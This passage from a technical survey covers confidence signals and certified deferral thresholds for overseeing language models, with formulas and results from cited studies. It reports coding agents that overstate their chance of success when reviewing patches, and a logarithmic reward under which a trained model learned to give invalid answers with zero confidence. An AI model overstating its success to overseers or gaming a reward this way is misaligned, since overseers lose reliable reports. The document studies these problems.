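| Monitor with a fixed alarm level | Whether to raise an alarm | Scores calibrated at the base rate found in deployment | Detection and false alarm rates, or F1 on a balanced test |
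| Human reviewer | How closely to check a case | Calibration within the kinds of case that the reviewer can tell apart | Calibration averaged over all cases |
| Any overseer of a multi-step agent | Whether to let a task run unattended | A bound on errors per task | Accuracy per step |

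## Obtaining a confidence signal from the model

An overseer can get a confidence number by asking the model for one, reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words, checking whether it gives the same answer when asked again, reading its internal activations, or training a second model to judge its answers. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer, and some need access that many providers don't offer.

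| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output | A few tokens, or one more call |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | Text output | One more answer per sample |
| Internal probe | Model weights and labelled answers | Almost none after training |
| Assessor model | Labelled answers | One run of a second model |

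### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right, then use software to read the number from the reply. Another method is to show the model its finished answer in a second call and ask how likely it is to be true.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested both methods on 99 trivia questions from TriviaQA. When the models gave their confidence along with the answer, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. When a second call asked for the confidence, the AUROCs were 0.920 and 0.959, so neither method was better for both models. The second call also made DeepSeek underconfident, as its reported confidence averaged 0.776 when 91% of its answers were right.

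The more common fault is overconfidence, and ordinary training can cause it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model answered 63% of questions correctly on a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, but nearly all its confidence reports were between 0.9 and 1. The reports had an AUROC of 0.50, which means they were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

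### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or compute the entropy at each position $t$,

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v^{(t)} \log p_v^{(t)},$$

where $p_v^{(t)}$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

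Exporting these numbers adds little overhead because the model computes the probabilities anyway. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports an overhead of about 2.4% for exporting entropy. Access is the main obstacle, since most frontier models now return only text.

Token probabilities also measure how predictable the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. A model that reasons before it answers has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. In the test by Damani and colleagues, token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36, but their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of any method tried on those questions. The probabilities were too high, but recalibration can fix that because they still tended to be higher for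 correct answers than for incorrect ones. On mathematics problems the AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance, so recalibration wouldn't have helped.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Software can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and use the fraction of new answers that match the original as a confidence score. It needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method works with any model, but each extra sample takes as much computation as an answer. With three extra samples, the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a threshold of 0.9 requires all three to match.

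Repeated samples come from the same model, so they can repeat the same misconception. Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, well below those of the confidence stated with the original answer. Averaging the two signals gave no reliable improvement.

### Probes that read internal activations

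A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that predicts correctness from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times, then fitted a linear regression to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy. The estimate is available before the model starts writing its answer.

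What a probe measures depends on where it reads the activations. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer et al., 2026) compared ten confidence methods on 11 models. One method was a probe that reads activations at the end of the question, and another was a probe that reads them at the end of the answer. On a set of questions about less popular topics, the question probe was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.08 against 0.14), but the answer probe was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.82). The question probe gives every answer to the same question the same score because it reads the activations before the model answers.

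Probes need the model's weights, so customers of most commercial models can't use them. They also don't always work well. A linear probe that Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions had an AUROC of just 0.55 on new questions of the same kind.

### A separate assessor model

An assessor is a second model that reads the question, and usually the answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. It can learn from labelled outputs alone, so it works for closed models too. Microsoft's document software, for example, uses a separate scoring model. Damani and colleagues trained an assessor as large as the model it judged. Its AUROC was 0.66 on the fact-combining questions and 0.78 on mathematics, but using it meant running a second large model for every case.

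A small assessor that sees only the question takes less compute but performs worse. In *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such an assessor's scores clustered around 0.5 and did little to separate questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Both assessors and probes also tended to lose their advantage on subjects outside their training data. Their labels describe the model that produced the training answers, so if the provider updates that model, the assessor will keep predicting the old version's mistakes.

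### Training a model to report honest confidence

Under a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a model gains nothing by reporting its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for inaccurate confidence, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the reported confidence, the reward is

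$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer.

| Reported confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest report earns the most. For any true probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

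The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model always does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An honest model earns 0.49 on average for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but only 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

The bonus for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can most easily reach that maximum by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

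The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, but adding the bonus to it doesn't fully solve this problem. The reward becomes $c + c\ln q + (1-c)\ln(1-q)$, and an honest model expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p=0.3$ this is $0.30 - 0.61 = -0.31$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is better. The honest attempt scores higher only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger bonus shrinks the range of $p$ in which deliberate errors score higher but never eliminates it, because the slope of the expected logarithmic penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough.

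Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, while the one trained with the logarithmic penalty gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right. But they had designed the game to keep the chance of success low. On the fact-combining questions, the logarithmic version was 59.5% accurate, not far below RLCR's 62.1%, so a flawed reward doesn't always produce the behavior it favors.

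On those questions, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34. RLCR helped less with the newer Qwen3-8B, reducing the ECE from 0.36 to 0.23 and reaching an AUROC of only 0.58.

Li and colleagues train the model to state its confidence before it answers. The model attempts each question several times, and the target for its confidence is the share of attempts that succeed. The confidence tokens are rewarded for matching that share and the answer tokens are rewarded separately for correctness, so the model can't increase its confidence reward by giving worse answers. Because the confidence statement comes first and takes about ten tokens, a deferral policy can send a hard question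 elsewhere before the model generates an answer. However, the stated confidence can't reflect mistakes the model makes later, while answering.

### Where models stand on a confidence test

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, with three runs per model. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words from books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question has four options, and the model reports its confidence from 0 to 100.

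Guessing at random and reporting 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both at 0.103, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point: it scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

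Part of a good Brier score comes from accuracy alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by reporting 0.827 for every answer. Its actual score of 0.103 therefore shows that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. All 15 models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

On the unknowable questions, strong models typically reported 25% confidence, which would be appropriate if they had no information about the answer. But they guessed correctly far more than 25% of the time, which suggests that some of the options revealed the answer.

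### Coding agents overestimate their success

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one step, whereas a coding agent may spend many minutes reading files, editing them and running programs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished patch, without running the tests, and estimated the chance that it worked.

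| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC values are a bigger problem for an overseer than the inflated averages. Gemini's reviews were practically useless for deciding which patches a person should check.

Seeing more of the work didn't clearly help. Agents that had only read the task and the existing code ranked the outcomes slightly better than agents that reviewed the finished patch, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. These differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Confidence fell over time on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed. A monitor that raised an alarm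 whenever confidence dropped would mostly have interrupted tasks at random.

Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before any work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### What bug-hunting prompts add

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. The ECE fell for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Since every model had been overconfident, anything that lowered their estimates would have had a similar effect. Comparing the drop in confidence on working patches with the drop on broken ones would be more informative.

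| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on broken patches | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT's confidence almost equally on correct and broken patches, so it didn't help tell them apart. Rescaling the original scores with a curve fitted to labelled outcomes reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But rescaling didn't change the order of the scores, so they remained a poor guide to which patches to check.

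For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on broken patches than on working ones, which no rescaling could have produced. One broken patch added a field to a list of data to fetch. The standard reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would leave the field out and gave the patch 25%. However, this difference between broken and working patches wasn't statistically significant for either model ($p = 0.18$ for Gemini and $p = 0.09$ for Claude), so the gain is plausible but unproven. Bug-hunting also raised the cost of a review from \$0.23 to \$0.52.

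### Why stated confidence works on trivia and fails on fabrications

Mason and Anand found the opposite of the trivia result. In four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, meaning that the models were usually more confident when they were wrong. Meyer and colleagues had found values near 0.95.

Most of the conflict probably comes from differences in the questions. Every TriviaQA question has an answer, and a model that has seen little about a topic can report low confidence. Half of Mason and Anand's 200 questions have no answer, because they concern invented people, diseases or papers, or future events. The models expressed more doubt about obviously unanswerable questions, such as what is in the next room. They were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a realistic name, where a fluent answer is easy to write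 and no fact contradicts it.

Meyer and colleagues also used much stronger models, and the strong models in *Confidence Bench* lowered their confidence on unknowable questions. But that test didn't include questions with false premises, so it doesn't show that larger models are free of the problem.

Both results also have weaknesses. The trivia figures depend on nine errors by one model and eight by the other, so one more error made with full confidence could have lowered the AUROC by about 0.1. For the fabrications, the scoring may exaggerate the inversion. Mason and Anand's AUROC for token entropy measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions. If they scored stated confidence the same way, a model that correctly and confidently said that a syndrome doesn't exist would have lowered the AUROC for stated confidence. Such replies may have been common, because the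 models responded acceptably in 75.8% of all cases, which is possible only if they handled at least half of the unanswerable questions well.

Reversing the ranking would make an AUROC of 0.3 as useful as 0.7, but only if the overseer could tell questions with false premises from ordinary trivia. Overseers seldom can, and the same reversal would ruin the ranking on ordinary trivia. The population clause of a contract should therefore specify whether it covers questions with false premises, and if it does, the labelled cases should include some.

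Token entropy did better on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.757. It failed on citations because a model can write a made-up reference fluently, while a real one requires specific details. The paper is inconsistent about whether fabrications generally have higher or lower entropy than facts, so anyone using the signal should check its direction on labelled cases.

Mason and Anand go further and argue that a supervisor who sees only text can't reliably tell knowledge from fabrication. One of their proofs uses a question about a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto. If the study exists, the honest reply gives its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the honest reply is to abstain. A model whose reply depends only on the question must behave the same way whether or not the study exists, so it can't give the honest reply more than half the time in both cases. The proof is valid, but its assumption is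 doubtful, because a real model's reply also depends on its training data, which is more likely to mention the study if the study exists. If the model had no trace of that difference, its token entropy couldn't reveal it either.

### Rewording the question and changing the answer

A confidence report should stay the same when only the wording of the request changes. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once by paraphrasing the request and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The reported confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rewording the confidence question in the hypothetical case about claims could change how 400 to 900 claims a month are treated.

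Xia and colleagues found much smaller effects. Across ten versions of a prompt, stated confidence typically varied by only 0.01 or 0.02 when the model's answer kept the same meaning. They changed the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", whereas Meyer and colleagues changed the request for confidence itself. Small changes to how the main task is worded may therefore be fairly safe, but a contract should fix the exact wording of the confidence question.

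Confidence should also change when the answer changes, but most methods did badly on this test. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the differences in confidence between groups with those within a group. On their sensitivity measure, where 0 means that confidence does not change with the answer, stated confidence scored 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on the less popular topics. The probability of the token "True" did better, scoring 0.18 and 0.25.

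An estimator with this weakness can still get good test scores. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built an estimator that bases its confidence on how hard each question is and ignores the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. In the claims case, such an estimator could identify difficult claims, but it would give the same confidence to both drafts if the model drafted a payment on one run and a refusal on the next.

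### Internal signals and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar examined the activations of three open models to find out why stated confidence differs from accuracy. They trained one probe to predict how often a model was right and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but largely doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

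Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them almost as far apart as random sets. This supports their conclusion for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the conclusion holds for much larger models, and the trivia results suggest that some of those state their confidence far more accurately.

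The directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly aligned (similarity up to 0.26) when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem. When it did both in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. This favors asking for confidence in a separate call, but in the trivia test a separate call helped only one of the two models.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. They added a vector to the activations while the model stated its confidence, which pushed the number towards the probe's estimate. For Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. An overseer with access to the activations could use the probe's estimate directly, so steering is more useful for a reader who sees only the model's text.

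### Choosing a signal

The choice of method depends first on access to the model. A customer of a closed model can usually use stated confidence, agreement or an assessor, while someone who runs an open model can also use token probabilities and probes.

The choice of signal also depends on when the overseer has to decide. A policy that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one saves the most money if it decides before either has answered, so a probe on the question or a confidence-first report suits it. A reviewer deciding whether to trust a particular draft needs a signal based on that draft, such as the probability the model assigns to "True", a probe on the finished answer or an assessor that reads it. Bug-hunting reviews are worth testing when mistakes have serious consequences, provided they improve the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the average confidence.

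The signal must also save more than it costs to obtain. In the invented claims case, using the three confidence levels saves 2 per claim compared with accepting every draft. If each extra draft cost 0.5, checking agreement among five of them would cost 2.5 per claim, which is more than even this good signal saves.

Candidate signals should be compared on the same labelled cases, with enough cases to tell the signals apart. With 100 coding tasks, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.62 ran from 0.50 to 0.75, so 100 tasks are too few to show which of two signals is better when their AUROCs differ by 0.05.

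A confidence signal should be compared with a trivial baseline, such as output length. Mason and Anand simulated an overseer who checks 30% of outputs and replaces any fabrications found with an abstention. Choosing which outputs to check by token entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%. Choosing them by length alone raised it to 87.6%, because fabrications tended to be wordier, and choosing them at random would have raised it to about 83%. Adding a lookup that checks whether cited sources exist brought accuracy to 91.8%. For citations, checking the source directly is better than any estimate of the model's confidence.

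## Recalibrating the signal and certifying a threshold

An overseer who has chosen a confidence signal still has to decide how high the number must be. Labelled cases can settle this in five steps:

1. Split the labelled cases at random into a fitting set and a certification set.
2. Use the fitting set to fit a map that turns each raw confidence into an estimated chance of being right.
3. Use the fitting set again to choose a threshold, either from costs or from an error budget.
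4. Apply the threshold to the certification set, count the errors among the accepted cases, and compute an upper limit on the selective risk.
5. Deploy the threshold if the limit is within the risk budget. Otherwise, refuse to certify it and send every case to review.

The certificate covers the whole system as it was when tested. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a proof checker to judge answers to mathematics problems, and its certificate covers everything from how the model generates candidate answers to how the software searches for proofs. Changing any part requires a new certificate.

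### Three maps

Recalibration maps are older than language models. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several on image and text classifiers and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, often worked best. Let $c$ be the raw confidence, $\operatorname{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ and $\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $T>0$:

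$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

Temperature scaling raises the odds of being right to the power $1/T$. With $T=2$, a report of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.99 becomes about 0.91. The usual way to fit $T$ is to pick the value that makes the observed outcomes most likely. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that if a small fitting set happens to contain no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every report into certainty. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the map can't make the model more confident than it was.

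Platt scaling adds a second number, $b$, which multiplies the odds by a constant:

$$\hat c = \sigma\big(a \operatorname{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=-\ln 3$, the report of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any formula. It finds the non-decreasing step function $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(g(c_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers at 0.9 were right less often than answers at 0.8, it gives both groups their pooled average.

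About 100 labels can be enough to fit a calibration map. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of closed models, Platt scaling on about that many labels reduced the ECE on unfamiliar subjects from 0.271 to 0.050. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.080.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling often reduced calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but did so by squeezing nearly all reports into a narrow range around the model's average accuracy. This preserves the order of the reports, but rounding them to two decimals afterward may merge levels that a threshold could have separated.

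### Why recalibration adds no discrimination

A map is strictly increasing if a higher raw confidence always becomes a higher recalibrated one. Suppose such a map turns 0.9 into 0.75. A case is then at or above 0.75 on the new scale exactly when it was at or above 0.9 on the old one, so the two thresholds accept the same cases. The same holds for every other threshold, so the overseer gains no new combination of acceptance rate and selective risk. AUROC also stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the cases.

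*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, by Jianru Shen, proves this and, perhaps unintentionally, gives an example. A model answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly with a confidence of 0.90. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.696, just under the threshold of 0.702, so the policy deferred the question. The policy accepted a correct answer whose confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.94. A threshold of 0.95 on the raw scale would have led to the same two decisions, but Platt scaling allowed the numbers to be read as probabilities.

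This result has a few exceptions:

- A Platt map with a negative $a$ reverses the order. This can happen when the raw signal is nearly useless, so the owner should check the sign.
- Isotonic regression creates ties, which take away possible thresholds. In Shen's tests it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one.
- Temperature scaling can reorder cases when software applies it to a full list of option probabilities and takes the largest as the confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) constructs two cases with three options each. At a temperature of 1, the first has the higher confidence (0.576 against 0.512), but at a temperature of 3 it has the lower (0.411 against 0.428). A higher temperature lifts all the unlikely options, and the first case has two of them while the second has one.
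- Separate maps for separate groups can improve the ranking, because the group is new information. Two maps would separate the windscreen and injury claims that share a report of 0.9 in the constructed claims case.

In practice, a single map behaves almost exactly as the proof requires. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models, subject by subject, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.003.

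### When temperature scaling can't work

Temperature scaling can't move a report across one half. A report above one half has odds greater than 1, and any positive power of a number greater than 1 is still greater than 1. Now take a model that always reports more than one half but is right less than half the time. Its average confidence stays above 0.5 at every temperature, and ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Therefore

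$$\mathrm{ECE} > 0.5 - \text{accuracy}.$$

Many small models fit this description. Qwen2.5-0.5B correctly answered 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions, so no temperature could bring its ECE below 0.276. The best temperature Shen found gave 0.283. Platt scaling reached 0.060, because its constant $b$ can push reports below one half. In eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and test, the search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100.

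*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found the same pattern on trivia questions without answer options. Llama-3.2-3B's raw ECE was 0.568, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. The two methods did about equally well on a multiple-choice test where the same model's raw ECE was only 0.176.

This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' good results with temperature scaling, because they applied it to a probability for every option. With four options, a very high temperature pulls all the probabilities towards 0.25. The barrier at one half exists only when the overseer has a single number.

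### What a threshold of 0.9 promises

If reports are calibrated, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals the average of their reports. With a threshold of 0.9, every one of those reports is at least 0.9, so accuracy is at least 90% on average, and usually well above it. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, prove the equivalent statement for error rates. Shen's paper makes the easy mistake of assuming that a threshold of 0.9 gives an accuracy of about 90%.

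In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options. Jev gave 877 answers a probability of 0.90 or more. Those probabilities averaged 0.982, and 98.3% of the answers were right.

This mistake wastes reviewers' time. In the constructed claims case, a threshold of 0.9 gives an accuracy of 97.25%. An insurer with an error budget of 10% might choose that threshold and send 2,000 claims a month to review, even though accepting all 10,000 would keep the error rate at 8.2%, within its budget.

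None of this holds if the reports aren't calibrated. Solar Decide, another model that Freyer and colleagues tested, had nearly the same average probability for answers above the cutoff (0.979), but only 89.2% of those answers were right. Across 13 models, the error rate above 0.90 ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%, so an overseer has to measure it for each model.

### Deriving the certificate

The observed error rate is a poor guarantee because a lucky sample can make a bad threshold look good. A Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the true error rate accounts for this luck using the exact binomial distribution.

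Fix the threshold before looking at the certification outcomes. The policy defers each case, accepts it rightly or accepts it wrongly. If the cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases, each accepted one is wrong with probability $R$, the true selective risk. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, show that the number of errors $K$ among $n$ accepted cases then follows a binomial distribution:

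$$P(K \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} R^{j}(1-R)^{n-j}$$

This probability falls as $R$ rises, since a worse policy is less likely to make few errors. Given $k$ observed errors, the upper limit $u$ is the value of $R$ at which the probability equals $\delta$. The limit is below the true risk only if the sample had so few errors that a result this good had a probability below $\delta$, which happens in at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples. The threshold passes if $u \le \alpha$.

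In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used this limit to build a classifier whose maximum error rate the user can choose. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the classifier accepted almost 60% of the photographs. They guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the model's top five guesses for at most 2% of those it accepted.

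With no errors, the sum has a single term, $(1-R)^n$, so certifying a budget of $\alpha$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The middle column below gives the result for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Risk budget | Accepted cases needed, one threshold | Accepted cases needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

These counts include only accepted cases, so a policy that accepts 60% of its cases needs about 100 labels to get 59. They are also minimums, because they assume no errors. One error raises the 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124.

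The independence of the test cases matters as much as their number. If all 59 of an insurer's test claims came from one hailstorm, the model could have got them all right for the same reason, and the results would be weak evidence of its accuracy on other claims.

### Paying for several thresholds

If an owner tries 20 thresholds on the certification set and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes could be far above 5%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of attempts. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which gives the last column of the table. Because the sample size depends on the logarithm of $\delta$, this only doubles the required sample size, and 400 thresholds would triple it. Labelling more cases after a failure and testing again counts as another attempt.

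Two other approaches avoid the correction. The owner can choose one threshold on the fitting set and test only that one, as in the five steps above. Or the owner can use fixed-sequence testing, which starts from the strictest threshold, tests each in turn at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most $\delta$. However, very strict thresholds accept few cases. If the first accepts only 20, it can't pass at a 10% budget even with no errors, and the procedure ends there. The sequence should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough cases to be able to pass.

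The constructed claims case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the insurer has a risk budget of 5% and a certification set of 400 claims.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit, $\delta=0.05$ | Upper limit, $\delta=0.05/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 240 | 2 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.92 | 320 | 9 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 33 | 8.3% | 10.9% | 11.7% |

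With the Bonferroni correction for three thresholds, only 0.99 passes. Fixed-sequence testing passes 0.99, then 0.92, and stops at 0.70. An insurer that had chosen 0.92 in advance could also certify that threshold. An insurer that used the Bonferroni correction would have to review the 0.92 band as well, which costs more than it saves.

A good threshold can also fail certification. The true selective risk at 0.92 is 2.75%, far below the budget, but a sample of 320 accepted claims passes only if it has nine errors or fewer, so the chance of failing is almost 40%. With 1,000 accepted claims, that chance would drop to about 2%. An owner should therefore calculate the chance of failing before paying for labels.

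Messoudi and Mansar tested certification on six datasets for tasks such as blocking harmful messages. The system had no person to defer to, so it had to take the cautious action whenever its confidence was too low. Thresholds picked by simple rules exceeded the error budget in roughly half of the settings, while certified thresholds exceeded it in 7.8%, with $\delta$ set at 10%.

When no threshold passes, the policy accepts nothing. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) certifies when a compressed model can stand in for the full one, and if no threshold passes, it sends every case to the full model. It warns against calling this a certified policy with zero risk, because the compressed model hasn't made any decisions.

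### Eleven small models

Shen applied the whole procedure to 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA and stated its confidence as a whole number. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option always came first, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Otherwise, a model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100%.

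Shen used 200 calibration questions for each of the 22 pairs of model and test, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a Bonferroni correction for every distinct confidence level. Shen fitted the map and certified the threshold on the same 200 questions. This is valid for a strictly increasing map, because fitting such a map can't change which sets of cases a threshold could accept.

Recalibration worked well, and Platt scaling reduced the ECE to about 0.02 in the best cases. Certification mostly failed, with only three pairs certified at a risk budget of 20% and none at 10%.

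| Certified at 20% | Test | Questions accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

One reason is that stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. Typical stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 whatever the model's size, so larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to that range. After Platt scaling, Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.03 on ARC-Challenge, but it answered only a quarter of the questions correctly and its confidence hardly distinguished those answers from the wrong ones. The two models certified on ARC-Challenge were accurate enough for the policy to accept nearly every answer. A certified threshold filtered out many answers only on TruthfulQA.

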